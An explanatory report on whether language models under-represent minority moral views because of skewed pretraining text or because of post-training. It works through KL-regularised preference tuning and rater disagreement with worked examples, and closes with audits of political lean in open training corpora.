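# Whether language models lose minority moral views through skewed training text or through post-training

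## The two explanations and what each predicts

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to express majority moral opinions and seldom express minority ones. Researchers have offered two explanations. The suppression explanation is that models learn the minority opinions in the first and longest phase of training, but a later phase, which teaches them to give answers people prefer, pushes those opinions out. The corpus explanation is that the human-written text used in the first phase contains too little of these opinions, so the model is already skewed when later training begins. Developers can address suppression by changing the later training, but they need other text to correct a skewed corpus.

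### The training stages

Training begins with pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching it to predict what comes next in a very large collection of documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who can write many characters, because continuing a forum argument well requires some model of the person arguing. A base model therefore has no settled answer to whether eating animals is morally wrong. It will probably continue the opening of an animal-rights pamphlet with the case against meat, and the opening of a barbecue cookbook with recipes. When the prompt doesn't indicate a perspective, the model's answer depends heavily on what usually follows such a question in the training text.

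All training after this is post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect instructions paired with good answers, and training raises the probability of each answer given its instruction. If most of the example answers on ethical topics summarise both sides and end by calling the matter a personal choice, the model will tend to answer the question about meat the same way, and answers like the pamphlet's or the cookbook's will become less likely. The choice of examples has a large effect. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model separately on two popular datasets. One dataset produced a model that was mostly neutral on immigration, and the other produced a more supportive model.

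Preference tuning comes next. Human raters, or a model used in their place, compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to these comparisons and train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but still uses the starting model as a reference. If most raters prefer an even-handed answer about meat to one that condemns eating it, the condemning answer becomes less likely for every user, including those who would have agreed with it.

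The penalty lets preference tuning reweight the starting model's answers but limits how far it moves from them. Developers can also limit drift in later training by mixing human-written text back in. Preference tuning normally follows SFT, so its starting model is usually already one step removed from the human text.

### Minority views and their populations

A minority moral view is a moral position that a small share of a stated population holds on a stated question. *Appendix* (Evans and Corichi, 2026), a set of tables from the Pew Research Center, reports that 4 percent of US adults consider eating meat morally wrong, 41 percent consider it morally acceptable, and 54 percent say it is not a moral issue. The share who consider it wrong is 7 percent among adults under 30, 8 percent among atheists, and 1 percent among white evangelical Protestants.

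Pew Research Center's *Religion in India* (2021) found that 39 percent of Indian adults, and 92 percent of Indian Jains, call themselves vegetarian. Two thirds of Indian Jains also avoid root vegetables, because pulling up the root destroys the whole plant, which Jain theology regards as violence. These figures measure practice, and a vegetarian doesn't necessarily think that everyone who eats meat does wrong.

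Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026), in *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, report the share of adults in 25 countries who find using contraceptives morally unacceptable. The share is 1 percent in Sweden, 2 percent in France and Germany, 8 percent in the United States, 47 percent in Nigeria and 48 percent in India. The median across the 25 countries is 8 percent. A moral view can therefore be marginal in most countries but held by nearly half of adults in a few.

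Corpus skew, the difference between a view's share in the training text and its share among people, depends on which people are counted. If 8 percent of the passages that judge contraception condemned it, the corpus would match American opinion but fall 40 points short of Indian opinion. For this reason, Wu and Bodhwani argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) that any claim about representation has to name its reference population. In their hypothetical example, two groups are the same size, and 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other favour an option. A model that swapped the two groups' opinions would still reproduce the overall 50–50 split.

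### Three kinds of loss

A model may never have learned a minority moral view because its training text contained too little of it. In that case, only a prompt that explains the view from scratch can bring it out. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), a study of how aligned models differ from base models, reports no evidence that alignment systematically suppressed particular viewpoints in the datasets it examined. However, its analysis does not cover information missing from base models, which it names as a crucial source of under-representation.

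A model may also have learned the view but leave it out of its default answer, the one it gives when the prompt names no perspective. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) calls this default collapse when the answers concentrate on one perspective. It can be harmless, as in the paper's example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products but switches once it learns that the user is vegan. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) found that language models usually recognised speciesism (discrimination by species) but mostly did not condemn it. They identified 86 percent of a set of speciesist statements as speciesist, but judged only 34 percent morally wrong, and only 28 percent of those about using animals for meat. The 28 percent is not comparable with Pew's 4 percent, because the statements were written to be speciesist, while Pew asked about eating meat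 as such.

The most serious loss is of steerability, when a model fails to express a view even though the prompt asks for it. Dierking and colleagues classify these failures by showing the model two answers and asking which one expresses a given perspective. They call a failure "won't" if the model picks correctly but still gives the other answer when told to adopt that perspective, and "can't" if it cannot identify the right answer. They then trained models toward one side of a cultural disagreement. The models had been highly steerable toward either side before this training, but most of their steering failures afterward were "can't" failures. So a tuned model that cannot identify a view may have lost the ability during tuning, and only a test of its base model can show whether it ever had it.

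### Strong and weak forms

The strong form of the suppression explanation holds that the base model gives minority views roughly the share they have among people and that preference tuning alone removes them. This fits well with the account by Marks and colleagues, in which pretraining teaches the model many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) supply a mechanism in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, where they prove that when groups of raters disagree, standard RLHF and DPO make the majority's answer far more probable than its support among the raters warrants. But their proof doesn't show whether the model's distribution was fair before preference tuning.

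Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's stances and that standard preference tuning changes them little, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets take nearly the same positions. When they built preference data in which the two answers clearly differed in values, preference tuning changed the model's stances. Post-training could therefore cause the loss of minority moral views even if preference tuning, in many real pipelines, does not.

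The strong corpus explanation holds that minority views are under-represented in the training text, that the base model reproduces this shortfall, and that post-training adds no further loss. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) provide some support for it in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every training dataset they sampled, and that across eight policy issues the stances in the data correlated strongly (0.88) with the models' stances, in most cases already at the base stage. This evidence is correlational, and it concerns left and right, neither of which is a small minority.

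*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) provides evidence on minority groups themselves. When asked to simulate people with several traits at once, models tended to drop race and religion, especially minority identities. In the open model Mistral-7B, the deficit was 7.3 points for race and 3.6 for religion before preference tuning. Tuning shifted these by −1.2 and +1.9 points, less than the study could reliably detect. A second open model showed the same pattern. Most of the suppression was therefore present before preference tuning, but the study measured identities rather than moral views, and a model that neglects a respondent's religion could still be able to describe what that religion teaches.

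The weaker position is that both the training text and post-training contribute. Which one matters more can then depend on how the loss is measured. Suppose 10 percent of people hold a view and 4 percent of the relevant text expresses it. The base model gives it in 4 percent of default answers and the tuned model in 0.5 percent, a drop due to post-training narrowing. In percentage points, the corpus accounts for most of the loss, 6 points out of 9.5. By ratio, post-training accounts for more, because it cut the view's share by a factor of 8 and the corpus cut it by a factor of 2.5.

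*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) shows one way the two causes can combine. After post-training on a lopsided mix of opinions, models that answered directly gave answers more lopsided than the mix. This amplification disappeared on questions outside the training data when the models reasoned before answering. Because the mix was in the post-training data, the result is little evidence about the effect of pretraining text.

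### Predictions

| | Suppression, strong form | Corpus, strong form | Both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's default answers | The view appears at about its share among people | The view appears below that share, near its share in the text | The view appears below its share among people |
| Change during post-training | Large fall at preference tuning, little before it | Little or no further fall | Further fall, at SFT, preference tuning or both |
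| Attempts at recovery | Prompts or light retraining restore the view without new text | Restoring the view's share takes new text or new examples | Undoing the narrowing restores only the base model's share |

The base model's answers distinguish the strong forms of the two explanations most clearly, provided that those answers reflect opinions and are not noise from a model that handles survey questions badly. Success in recovering a view with a prompt is harder to interpret, because a model can learn a view well even when the training text badly under-represents it. For example, a base model that almost never condemns eating meat unprompted may write a convincing Jain sermon against it when the prompt begins one. Such success therefore refutes the claim that the model never learned the view, but it does not rule out skewed training text.

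Failure to steer a model toward a view is also ambiguous. Dierking and colleagues took models whose steerability had fallen to near zero and briefly trained them to recognise which answer expressed which perspective. Steerability rose above 90 percent on questions the models had not seen, while their default answers mostly stayed the same. Some of the gain may have come from the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts. Even so, a view that seemed lost returned after a few training updates, which is hard to explain if the model had never learned it.

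The corpus explanation predicts that a view will be hard to restore through preference tuning if the starting model gives it almost no probability. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference-learning methods, points out that DPO's implicit reward is undefined for any answer to which the reference model gives zero probability, and poorly calibrated where the probability is small. Language models rarely give any string of words a probability of exactly zero, so the small probabilities matter more in practice. RLHF has a related problem because it learns from answers the model samples, so it can't reinforce a view the model never produces.

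### Measuring the loss

Testing these predictions requires comparing opinion distributions, which are the shares of a population that choose each answer, or the probabilities a model assigns to each. For example, a population might split 5, 40 and 55 percent across the three options in the question about meat, which is close to the American figures.

Entropy measures the spread of one distribution. It is −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), where P(y) is the share of answers that choose option y and the sum is over all options. It is zero when everyone agrees and highest when all options are equally likely, reaching 1.58 bits for three options. The other two measures compare a population P with a model Q. Total variation distance, ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the average divergence of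 P and Q from their mean M, where the divergence of P is Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/M(y)) and that of Q is defined the same way. Both distances run from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| | Wrong | Acceptable | Not a moral issue | Entropy (bits) | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 5% | 40% | 55% | 1.22 | – | – |
| Model A | 0% | 43% | 57% | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
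| Model B | 5% | 50% | 45% | 1.23 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Model C | 5% | 65% | 30% | 1.14 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Model A never calls eating meat wrong, yet it scores best of the three on total variation. Jensen-Shannon distance penalises the missing answer more heavily and ranks model B first, but it still ranks A above C, which preserves the minority view in full. Entropy does fall for model A, but it doesn't depend on which answer has which share, so a model that gave 55 percent to "wrong" and 5 percent to "not a moral issue" would have the same entropy as the population.

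The rarer a view is, the less its loss may show up in an overall distance. Dropping a view held by 5 percent of people can produce a total variation distance of as little as 0.05, and for a view held by 1 percent, as little as 0.01. Wu and Bodhwani recommend also reporting how a model treats low-frequency answers, which requires enough samples to detect them. If a model expresses a view with 5 percent probability, ten sampled answers will miss it about 60 percent of the time, and it takes 59 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

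Scores and coverage also diverge in real training runs. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised four models' scores for agreement with human values across cultures, while the average number of answers they chose from fell from about 2.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. The scores rose mostly because the models picked the majority's answer more often. But for one Nigerian persona, a Qwen model's alignment score fell from 51.5 to 37.6.

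## How corpus shares and preference tuning combine in theory

### What pretraining reproduces

Pretraining adjusts a model to make the text in its corpus as probable as possible. The loss on each continuation is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose the possible answers y to a question occur in the corpus with shares q(y), and the model gives them probabilities π(y). The average loss is then −Σ q(y) log π(y), which is smallest when π(y) = q(y) for every answer. An ideal base model therefore reproduces each answer's share of the text, which can differ from the share of people who hold that view.

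For example, suppose that 20 percent of people hold a moral view but only 5 percent of the passages that answer the question express it. With natural logarithms, a model that assigns the view a probability of 5 percent has an average loss of 0.20. A model that matched public opinion by assigning it 20 percent would have a loss of 0.29, so further pretraining would lower that probability. People affect the loss only through what they write, and someone who publishes a hundred essays affects it a hundred times.

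A model that gave a minority view no probability would have an infinite loss if even one training passage expressed that view. Pretraining therefore spreads probability over whatever the text contains, including rare views. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this mode covering when it discusses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the same loss. The usual measure of how far the model's distribution π is from the text's distribution q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖π) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/π(y)), which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Minimising the pretraining loss is equivalent to minimising KL(q‖π), which becomes large when the text contains answers to which the model gives almost no probability.

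### The optimum with a KL penalty

RLHF has a different objective. It maximises the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting model:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, π_ref is the starting (or reference) model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The tuned distribution now comes first in the divergence, and this reversal matters for rare views. For simplicity, we first assume that preference tuning starts from the base model, with no SFT in between.

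The best possible π follows in three steps. Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the reward and the penalty combine into a single sum, −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))]. Next, dividing π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) by its total over all answers, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π = π*, which is also the optimum for DPO. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity to treat KL-penalised reinforcement learning as movement toward a fixed target distribution.

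For any two answers a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The tuned odds are the starting odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as belief updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A view rare in the training text has a low prior, and a smaller β gives more weight to the evidence from raters.

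### Divided raters

Slocum and colleagues derive the fitted reward when raters disagree. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers a to b is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))), where r is the reward score. Developers fit the scores with a logarithmic loss, so the best fit reproduces the split among raters, just as pretraining reproduces shares of text. If a share p prefers a, the fitted reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)), so an ideal reward model represents an 80/20 split as 80/20.

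The distortion comes from maximising this reward. If p is the share of raters who prefer an answer, substituting the gap into the odds formula shows that tuning multiplies the starting odds by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). In Slocum and colleagues' notation, an answer's tuned probability is proportional to π_ref(y) p^(1/β), where π_ref(y) is its probability under the base model. They give typical β values of 0.01 to 0.1, so tuning raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 80 percent of raters prefer one answer, β is 0.1 and the base model gives both answers equal probability, the tuned model gives the majority answer 99.9999 percent of the time. With the same equal starting probabilities, a 51/49 split becomes about 98/2 when β is 0.01.

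The result extends to more than two answers if p stands for the share of raters who like an answer best, provided that a single set of scores can describe the raters' preferences. No such scores exist if, for instance, a majority prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Where the result holds, small minorities do especially badly. If raters split 5, 40 and 55 percent across the three answers to the question about eating meat, a base model that gave all three equal probability would end up giving them about 0.000000004, 4 and 96 percent at a β of 0.1.

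*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability if the starting model does, and presents this as a guarantee against collapse. The guarantee is weak for opinions, because an answer that appears once in a million samples satisfies it.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the collapse to the KL penalty. It rewards high entropy and discourages answers that are improbable under the starting model, and a single β controls both. A developer who raises β to get more varied answers therefore also keeps the trained model closer to the starting model. The paper's alternative, Soft Preference Learning, weights the two parts separately.

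Weakening the penalty doesn't help, however. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a model trained without the penalty when raters split 51/49. Since the majority answer has a slightly higher reward, the model maximises its average reward by giving that answer every time.

### The starting model's share of the bias

Xiao and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the starting model. At a β of 1, the tuned odds are the starting odds times the raters' odds, so the tuned model matches the raters only if the starting model gave the two answers equal probability. In the earlier example, 20 percent of people hold a view that 5 percent of the text expresses. If 20 percent of raters prefer the answer expressing that view, the tuned odds are 1/19 × 1/4, or 1 to 76, and the view's share falls to 1.3 percent even with perfectly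 representative raters and a perfect reward model.

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the starting model gives one of two answers almost no probability and the tuned model does the same whatever the raters prefer. To see how common such lopsided starting probabilities are, they sampled pairs of answers from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting models' relative probabilities for the two answers clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward models' preferences were spread much more evenly. This is weak evidence of lopsided opinions, because Xiao and colleagues suspect that much of the clustering comes from differences in length. The probability of a text shrinks with every added word, so a long answer can be far less probable than a short one that takes the same position.

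GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) combine the two effects in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to work out when the optimum itself is diverse. If two answers have equal rewards, the optimum keeps their starting odds, whatever the value of β. If their starting probabilities are equal, a small difference in reward can make one answer far more likely than the other. At a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely. Narrow output can therefore be the correct solution to the problem developers set, in which case better optimisation would not make it more diverse.

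The two explanations for the loss of minority moral views correspond to the rewards and the starting odds. The rewards reflect the raters' preferences, which the suppression explanation emphasises, and the starting odds reflect the skew of the training text.

### A worked example

Suppose again that 20 percent of people hold the view and 5 percent of the relevant text expresses it. Suppose also that 60 percent of raters prefer a majority answer to one expressing the view. This split is more even than the one in public opinion, which is plausible because raters also judge clarity and tone, and some will prefer a well-written answer they disagree with.

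The odds of the view are 1 to 4 among people and 1 to 19 in the text, so corpus skew divides the odds by 4.75. Preference tuning then divides them by 1.5^(1/β), which is about 58 at a β of 0.1. This leaves odds of roughly 1 to 1,096.

| Raters preferring the majority answer | β | Skew divides the odds by | Tuning divides the odds by | Final share | Final share if the text had matched opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
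| 50% | any | 4.75 | 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 60% | 1 | 4.75 | 1.5 | 3.4% | 14% |
| 60% | 0.26 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 1.1% | 5% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 4.75 | 58 | 0.09% | 0.43% |

When raters are indifferent, the skew accounts for all of the view's lost share. At a β of 1, the skew reduces the share more than tuning does. The two effects are equal at a β of about 0.26, and at 0.1 tuning has a much larger effect. As the final column shows, correcting only the corpus at a β of 0.1 would raise the view's share almost fivefold but still leave it below half a percent.

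The two factors multiply, so both explanations can be true. The factors of 4.75 and 58 stay the same whichever cause comes first in the calculation, but the percentage points attributed to each cause depend on the order. At a β of 0.1, the view loses 15 points to the corpus and then about 5 to tuning. If the text had matched opinion, tuning alone would have removed more than 19 points.

The KL penalty protects the view so poorly because deleting a rare answer hardly changes the overall distribution, and the rarer the answer, the smaller the penalty. Removing a 5 percent view completely adds only −log(0.95), or about 0.05, to KL(π‖π_ref). At a β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.005 units of reward. This is less than the gain from deletion, which is 5 percent of the reward gap of log 1.5, or about 0.02. At a β of 1, the penalty for complete deletion rises to 0.05 and exceeds the gain.

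Reversing the KL divergence helps somewhat. GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the optimum for a penalty of β KL(π_ref‖π), which grows without limit as the tuned model's probability for a view approaches zero. With the same numbers and a β of 0.1, the view's share under their formula is about 1 percent, which is eleven times its share in the table but only a fifth of its share in the training text. Xiao and colleagues prove more generally that replacing KL with other f-divergences, the broad family of measures that includes KL, does not remove the starting model's bias.

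Tuning could also raise the view's share. Restoring it to 20 percent would require multiplying the view's odds in the base model by 4.75. That would take about 54 percent of raters preferring the minority answer at a β of 0.1, and 83 percent at a β of 1. With the weak penalties that Slocum and colleagues describe as typical, a small change in who the raters are could therefore outweigh a large skew in the text.

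How the two factors compare in real models depends on the view's share of the text, the split among raters and the strength of tuning in practice, none of which can be determined from theory.

### Retraining on a model's own outputs

Models increasingly learn from text that earlier models produced, and developers often mix in human text as an anchor. A toy model shows what this can preserve. Let half of each round's training data be human text in which the view has a 5 percent share. The other half comes from the current model, sharpened by squaring the odds between the majority and minority answers. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5, a setting that favours likelier outputs, does this to one-word answers. If each new model reproduces its training mix exactly, a share s becomes

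0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × s²/(s² + (1 − s)²)

Starting at 5 percent, the view's share falls to 2.6 percent after one round and then settles near 2.5. If the model started at 20 percent, the share would drop to 5.4 percent in one round and settle at the same level. Without human text, the share would fall from 5 percent to 0.28 percent and then to 0.0008 percent. Human text keeps the view from vanishing because it makes up half of every training set and always contains the view at 5 percent, but nothing in the process moves the view toward its share among people. If the human text contained the view at 20 percent instead, the share would settle near 10.7 percent.

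In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study a model trained repeatedly on its own selected outputs. In each round, the model generates several candidates, a person picks one, and the model trains on the picks. When the number of candidates is very large, t rounds have the same effect as RLHF with a β of 1/t. Ten rounds with raters who split 60/40 would therefore divide a minority view's odds by 58, as in the worked example, even though the process never explicitly maximises a reward. If no human data is added, the model converges to the answers with the highest reward.

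Their conclusions change when part of each round's data comes from a fixed reference, such as human data. If curated output is a small enough share of the data, they prove that the model's KL divergence from the reference never exceeds a fixed bound. With two candidates per choice and curated output making up one third of the data, the bound is 0.69. That bound still allows a view with a 5 percent share to disappear, since deleting it adds only 0.05 to the divergence. The mixing itself protects the view better, because when two thirds of the data is human, the view always keeps at least two thirds of its share in the human text, however people curate the rest.

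Ferbach and colleagues tested the process on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten equally common classes. When they selected images that a classifier labelled as planes, the model's output collapsed to planes. When they instead selected images that the classifier labelled with high confidence, whatever the class, the class proportions still became steadily more unequal. Mixing in real images kept the proportions roughly equal while the average reward still rose for a time. But the real images were already balanced, and mixing in human text that under-represents a moral view would likewise keep that view under-represented.

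Ferbach and colleagues extend work by Bertrand and others on retraining models without selecting among their outputs. They prove that a model retrained this way on both real and synthetic data can converge to the best fit it can achieve to the real data. This no longer holds once users choose which outputs to keep, as *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) also notes. A model that had matched the human text exactly would then drift away from it in the next round.

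### Training that stops before the optimum

The formulas describe the end point of training, which real runs seldom reach. Stopping early keeps a model closer to its starting distribution, and Xiao and colleagues accept that this reduces the bias, although the training target stays biased. In their one-sided training experiments, Dierking and colleagues found that defaults narrowed further with more steps or a weaker penalty. A developer who sets β to 0.1 may therefore see much less narrowing than the factor of 58.

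But a training run can also narrow a model more than the optimum requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. In theory, the ratio of 1s to 2s should have stayed the same as in the starting model, but all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended with a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

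Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) show in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that when training maximises average reward, the log-odds between answers i and j change at the rate p_i a_i − p_j a_j, where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average. If two answers earn the same reward, the more common one gets a larger update because the model produces it more often. Suppose a model gives the majority view 75 percent of the time, the minority view 5 percent, and a badly formatted answer 20 percent. If raters like both views equally and dislike only the bad formatting, the update for the majority view is initially fifteen times as large as the update for the minority view.

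This drift occurs only while some worse answers remain, because all the a terms are zero when every answer earns the same reward. A KL penalty opposes the drift, and in principle enough exact training would return the model to the penalised optimum. In a run of ordinary length, though, the base model's odds may change even when raters are indifferent. The loss would then appear during post-training even though nobody preferred the majority view, and the corpus would have determined which view lost.

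A moral view can also be expressed in many different texts, whereas the two-answer formula treats it as a single answer. Its odds after tuning depend on the combined weight of those texts. When β is small, the highest-scoring texts make up most of that weight. Two views with the same average reward can therefore end up with very different shares if the best-written answer for one scores slightly higher than the best-written answer for the other. A view that is rare in the corpus may be at a disadvantage here, since the model has had fewer good statements of it to learn from.

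### Raters with skews of their own

The worked example treats the raters' split as independent of the corpus, but it may not be. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators systematically favour familiar text, and they report finding this "typicality bias" in preference datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which draws on their work, says that annotators tend to favour answers to which base models assign higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct, and that collecting more preference data does not remove the effect.

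Suppose raters have no moral preference between two answers, but their reward includes a small bonus for familiarity, α log π_ref(y). By the odds formula, tuning then raises the starting odds to the power 1 + α/β. If α and β are both 0.1, it squares them, and a view with 5 percent of the text falls to 0.28 percent of the tuned model's answers. Comparing the base and tuned models would make this fall look like an effect of post-training, although tuning would have had much less to amplify without the skew in the text. No study cited here measures α for moral opinions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

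Using models as raters may not avoid the problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that model judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Its main finding is that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preference for predictable writing when it judges. If so, much of that preference may come from pretraining.

Rater pools can also fail to represent the wider population. Ferbach and colleagues cite a dataset of rated AI images in which, according to its documentation, most raters came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Condemnation of contraception is far more common in India than in the United States, so most raters in such a pool could oppose that view even if the training text covered it fairly.

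Some disagreement among raters is error. Slocum and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 37 percent in a widely used preference dataset, much of it probably random. Random errors pull the recorded split toward 50/50, which weakens the effect of tuning. If a quarter of the labels in their 80/20 case were reversed at random, the recorded split would be 65/35, and at a β of 0.1 tuning would multiply the majority's odds by about 490 instead of a million. Errors are also a reason to want some sharpening because, as Slocum and colleagues point out, favouring the majority answer filters out individual mistakes, much as a vote does. This helps when one answer is better and the raters are unreliable, but it also discards sincere minority moral views, because the data don't distinguish dissent from error.

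### The different objective of SFT

In most real pipelines, the π_ref in the formulas is the SFT model, not the base model. SFT uses no reward and, in its standard form, no penalty for moving away from the base model. Its loss is the same as in pretraining, with example answers in place of the corpus. At the optimum, the model reproduces the shares in the examples, regardless of the base model's odds. If every question comes with a single target answer, as in Dierking and colleagues' experiments, the optimal model gives that answer a probability of one.

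SFT therefore doesn't necessarily make a model's output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that models can start out either less or more varied than the target data, and that SFT can bring them closer to it in both cases. If the view made up 20 percent of the SFT examples, training on them could in principle correct a base model that gave it 5 percent.

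Researchers disagree about what SFT does to views that its examples leave out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that SFT pulls probability away from old behaviour to cover the new examples, while reinforcement learning can shift toward rewarded answers without disturbing other behaviour. It attributes this difference to the direction of the KL divergence that each method minimises. GX-Chen and colleagues object that the usual intuitions about direction hold only for models too simple to fit their target. A flexible model can match its target whichever direction it minimises, so whether it keeps a view depends on whether the target contains that view.

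In practice SFT is short and covers a limited range of questions, so the base model's odds probably persist on questions the examples barely cover. A corpus share of 5 percent could then reach preference tuning almost unchanged on one moral question, while on another the SFT examples could already have raised it to 20 percent or cut it to zero.

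## What audits of training text show about skew

The calculations so far took a view's share of the training text as given. Measuring that share requires published training data and a reliable way to label the position each document takes. Measuring skew also requires a survey of people's views for comparison. The closest audit covers political positions, which overlap with moral ones on subjects such as gay rights and abortion.

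### Political documents in open training data

Ceron and colleagues chose three models with published training corpora that do not overlap: OLMo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B. OLMo 3's developers used 90 percent of its pretraining computation on Dolma 3, a broad web corpus, and the rest on Dolmino 3, which is smaller and more heavily filtered. Falcon 2 was trained on RefinedWeb and Pythia on the Pile. Only OLMo 3's developers also released their SFT and DPO data.

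The researchers drew uniform random samples, aiming for 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of the other datasets except the DPO data, which they processed in full. They excluded code, mathematics and non-English text. Two open language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model gave a document a political label, the researchers used that label. If one model chose left and the other right, they used Gemma's label.

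| Data | Use | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, final pretraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
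| SFT data | OLMo 3 | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| DPO data | OLMo 3 | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Post-training data contains less political text overall than pretraining data, and that text is more lopsided. Right-leaning documents make up 36 percent of the documents that take a side in Dolma 3, a pretraining dataset, but only 14 percent of those in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data.

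The labels contain errors. On 2,923 hand-labelled US news articles, the two models together found 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones, and about four in five of their political labels were correct. On 145 hand-labelled training documents, they found 81 percent of the left-leaning documents and 89 percent of the right-leaning ones. Because they missed a larger share of left-leaning documents in both tests, the true ratios may be higher than those in the table.

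False alarms are harder to rule out. In the news test, the models gave a political label to 14 percent of the neutral articles. The rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, since only 6 percent of Dolma 3 received a political label. But even a 1 percent false-alarm rate would account for about a sixth of those labels if 94 percent of the corpus is neutral.

As a check, Ceron and colleagues looked at which news outlets the documents came from. In the three corpora that record web addresses, 80 to 86 percent of the documents they could match to a left- or right-leaning outlet came from left-leaning ones. This agrees with the labels, although 74 of the 94 outlets on their list were left-leaning.

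None of these figures is yet a measure of corpus skew, because the study does not compare them with the opinions of any population.

### From documents to model answers

Ceron and colleagues compared the data with the models on eight policy issues. The one closest to morality is "liberal society", which covers civil rights, gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, labelled each document's position on each issue. Averaged over the issues, 78 percent of its labels were correct (precision), and it found 84 percent of the true cases (recall). The two human annotators who prepared the test documents agreed only moderately on liberal society, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

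If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the dataset's stance is (S − O)/(S + O), which runs from −1 to 1. The researchers measured the models' stances with 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. They put each statement to a model in 72 combinations of wording and instruction and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

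Every dataset leaned the same way on all eight issues. OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its tuned versions, although two of its eight stances were too weak to distinguish from zero. The base model's stances correlated at 0.92 with those in Dolma 3, and the model's stances after SFT correlated at 0.96 with those in the SFT data. The political lean was therefore present before post-training, as the corpus explanation predicts.

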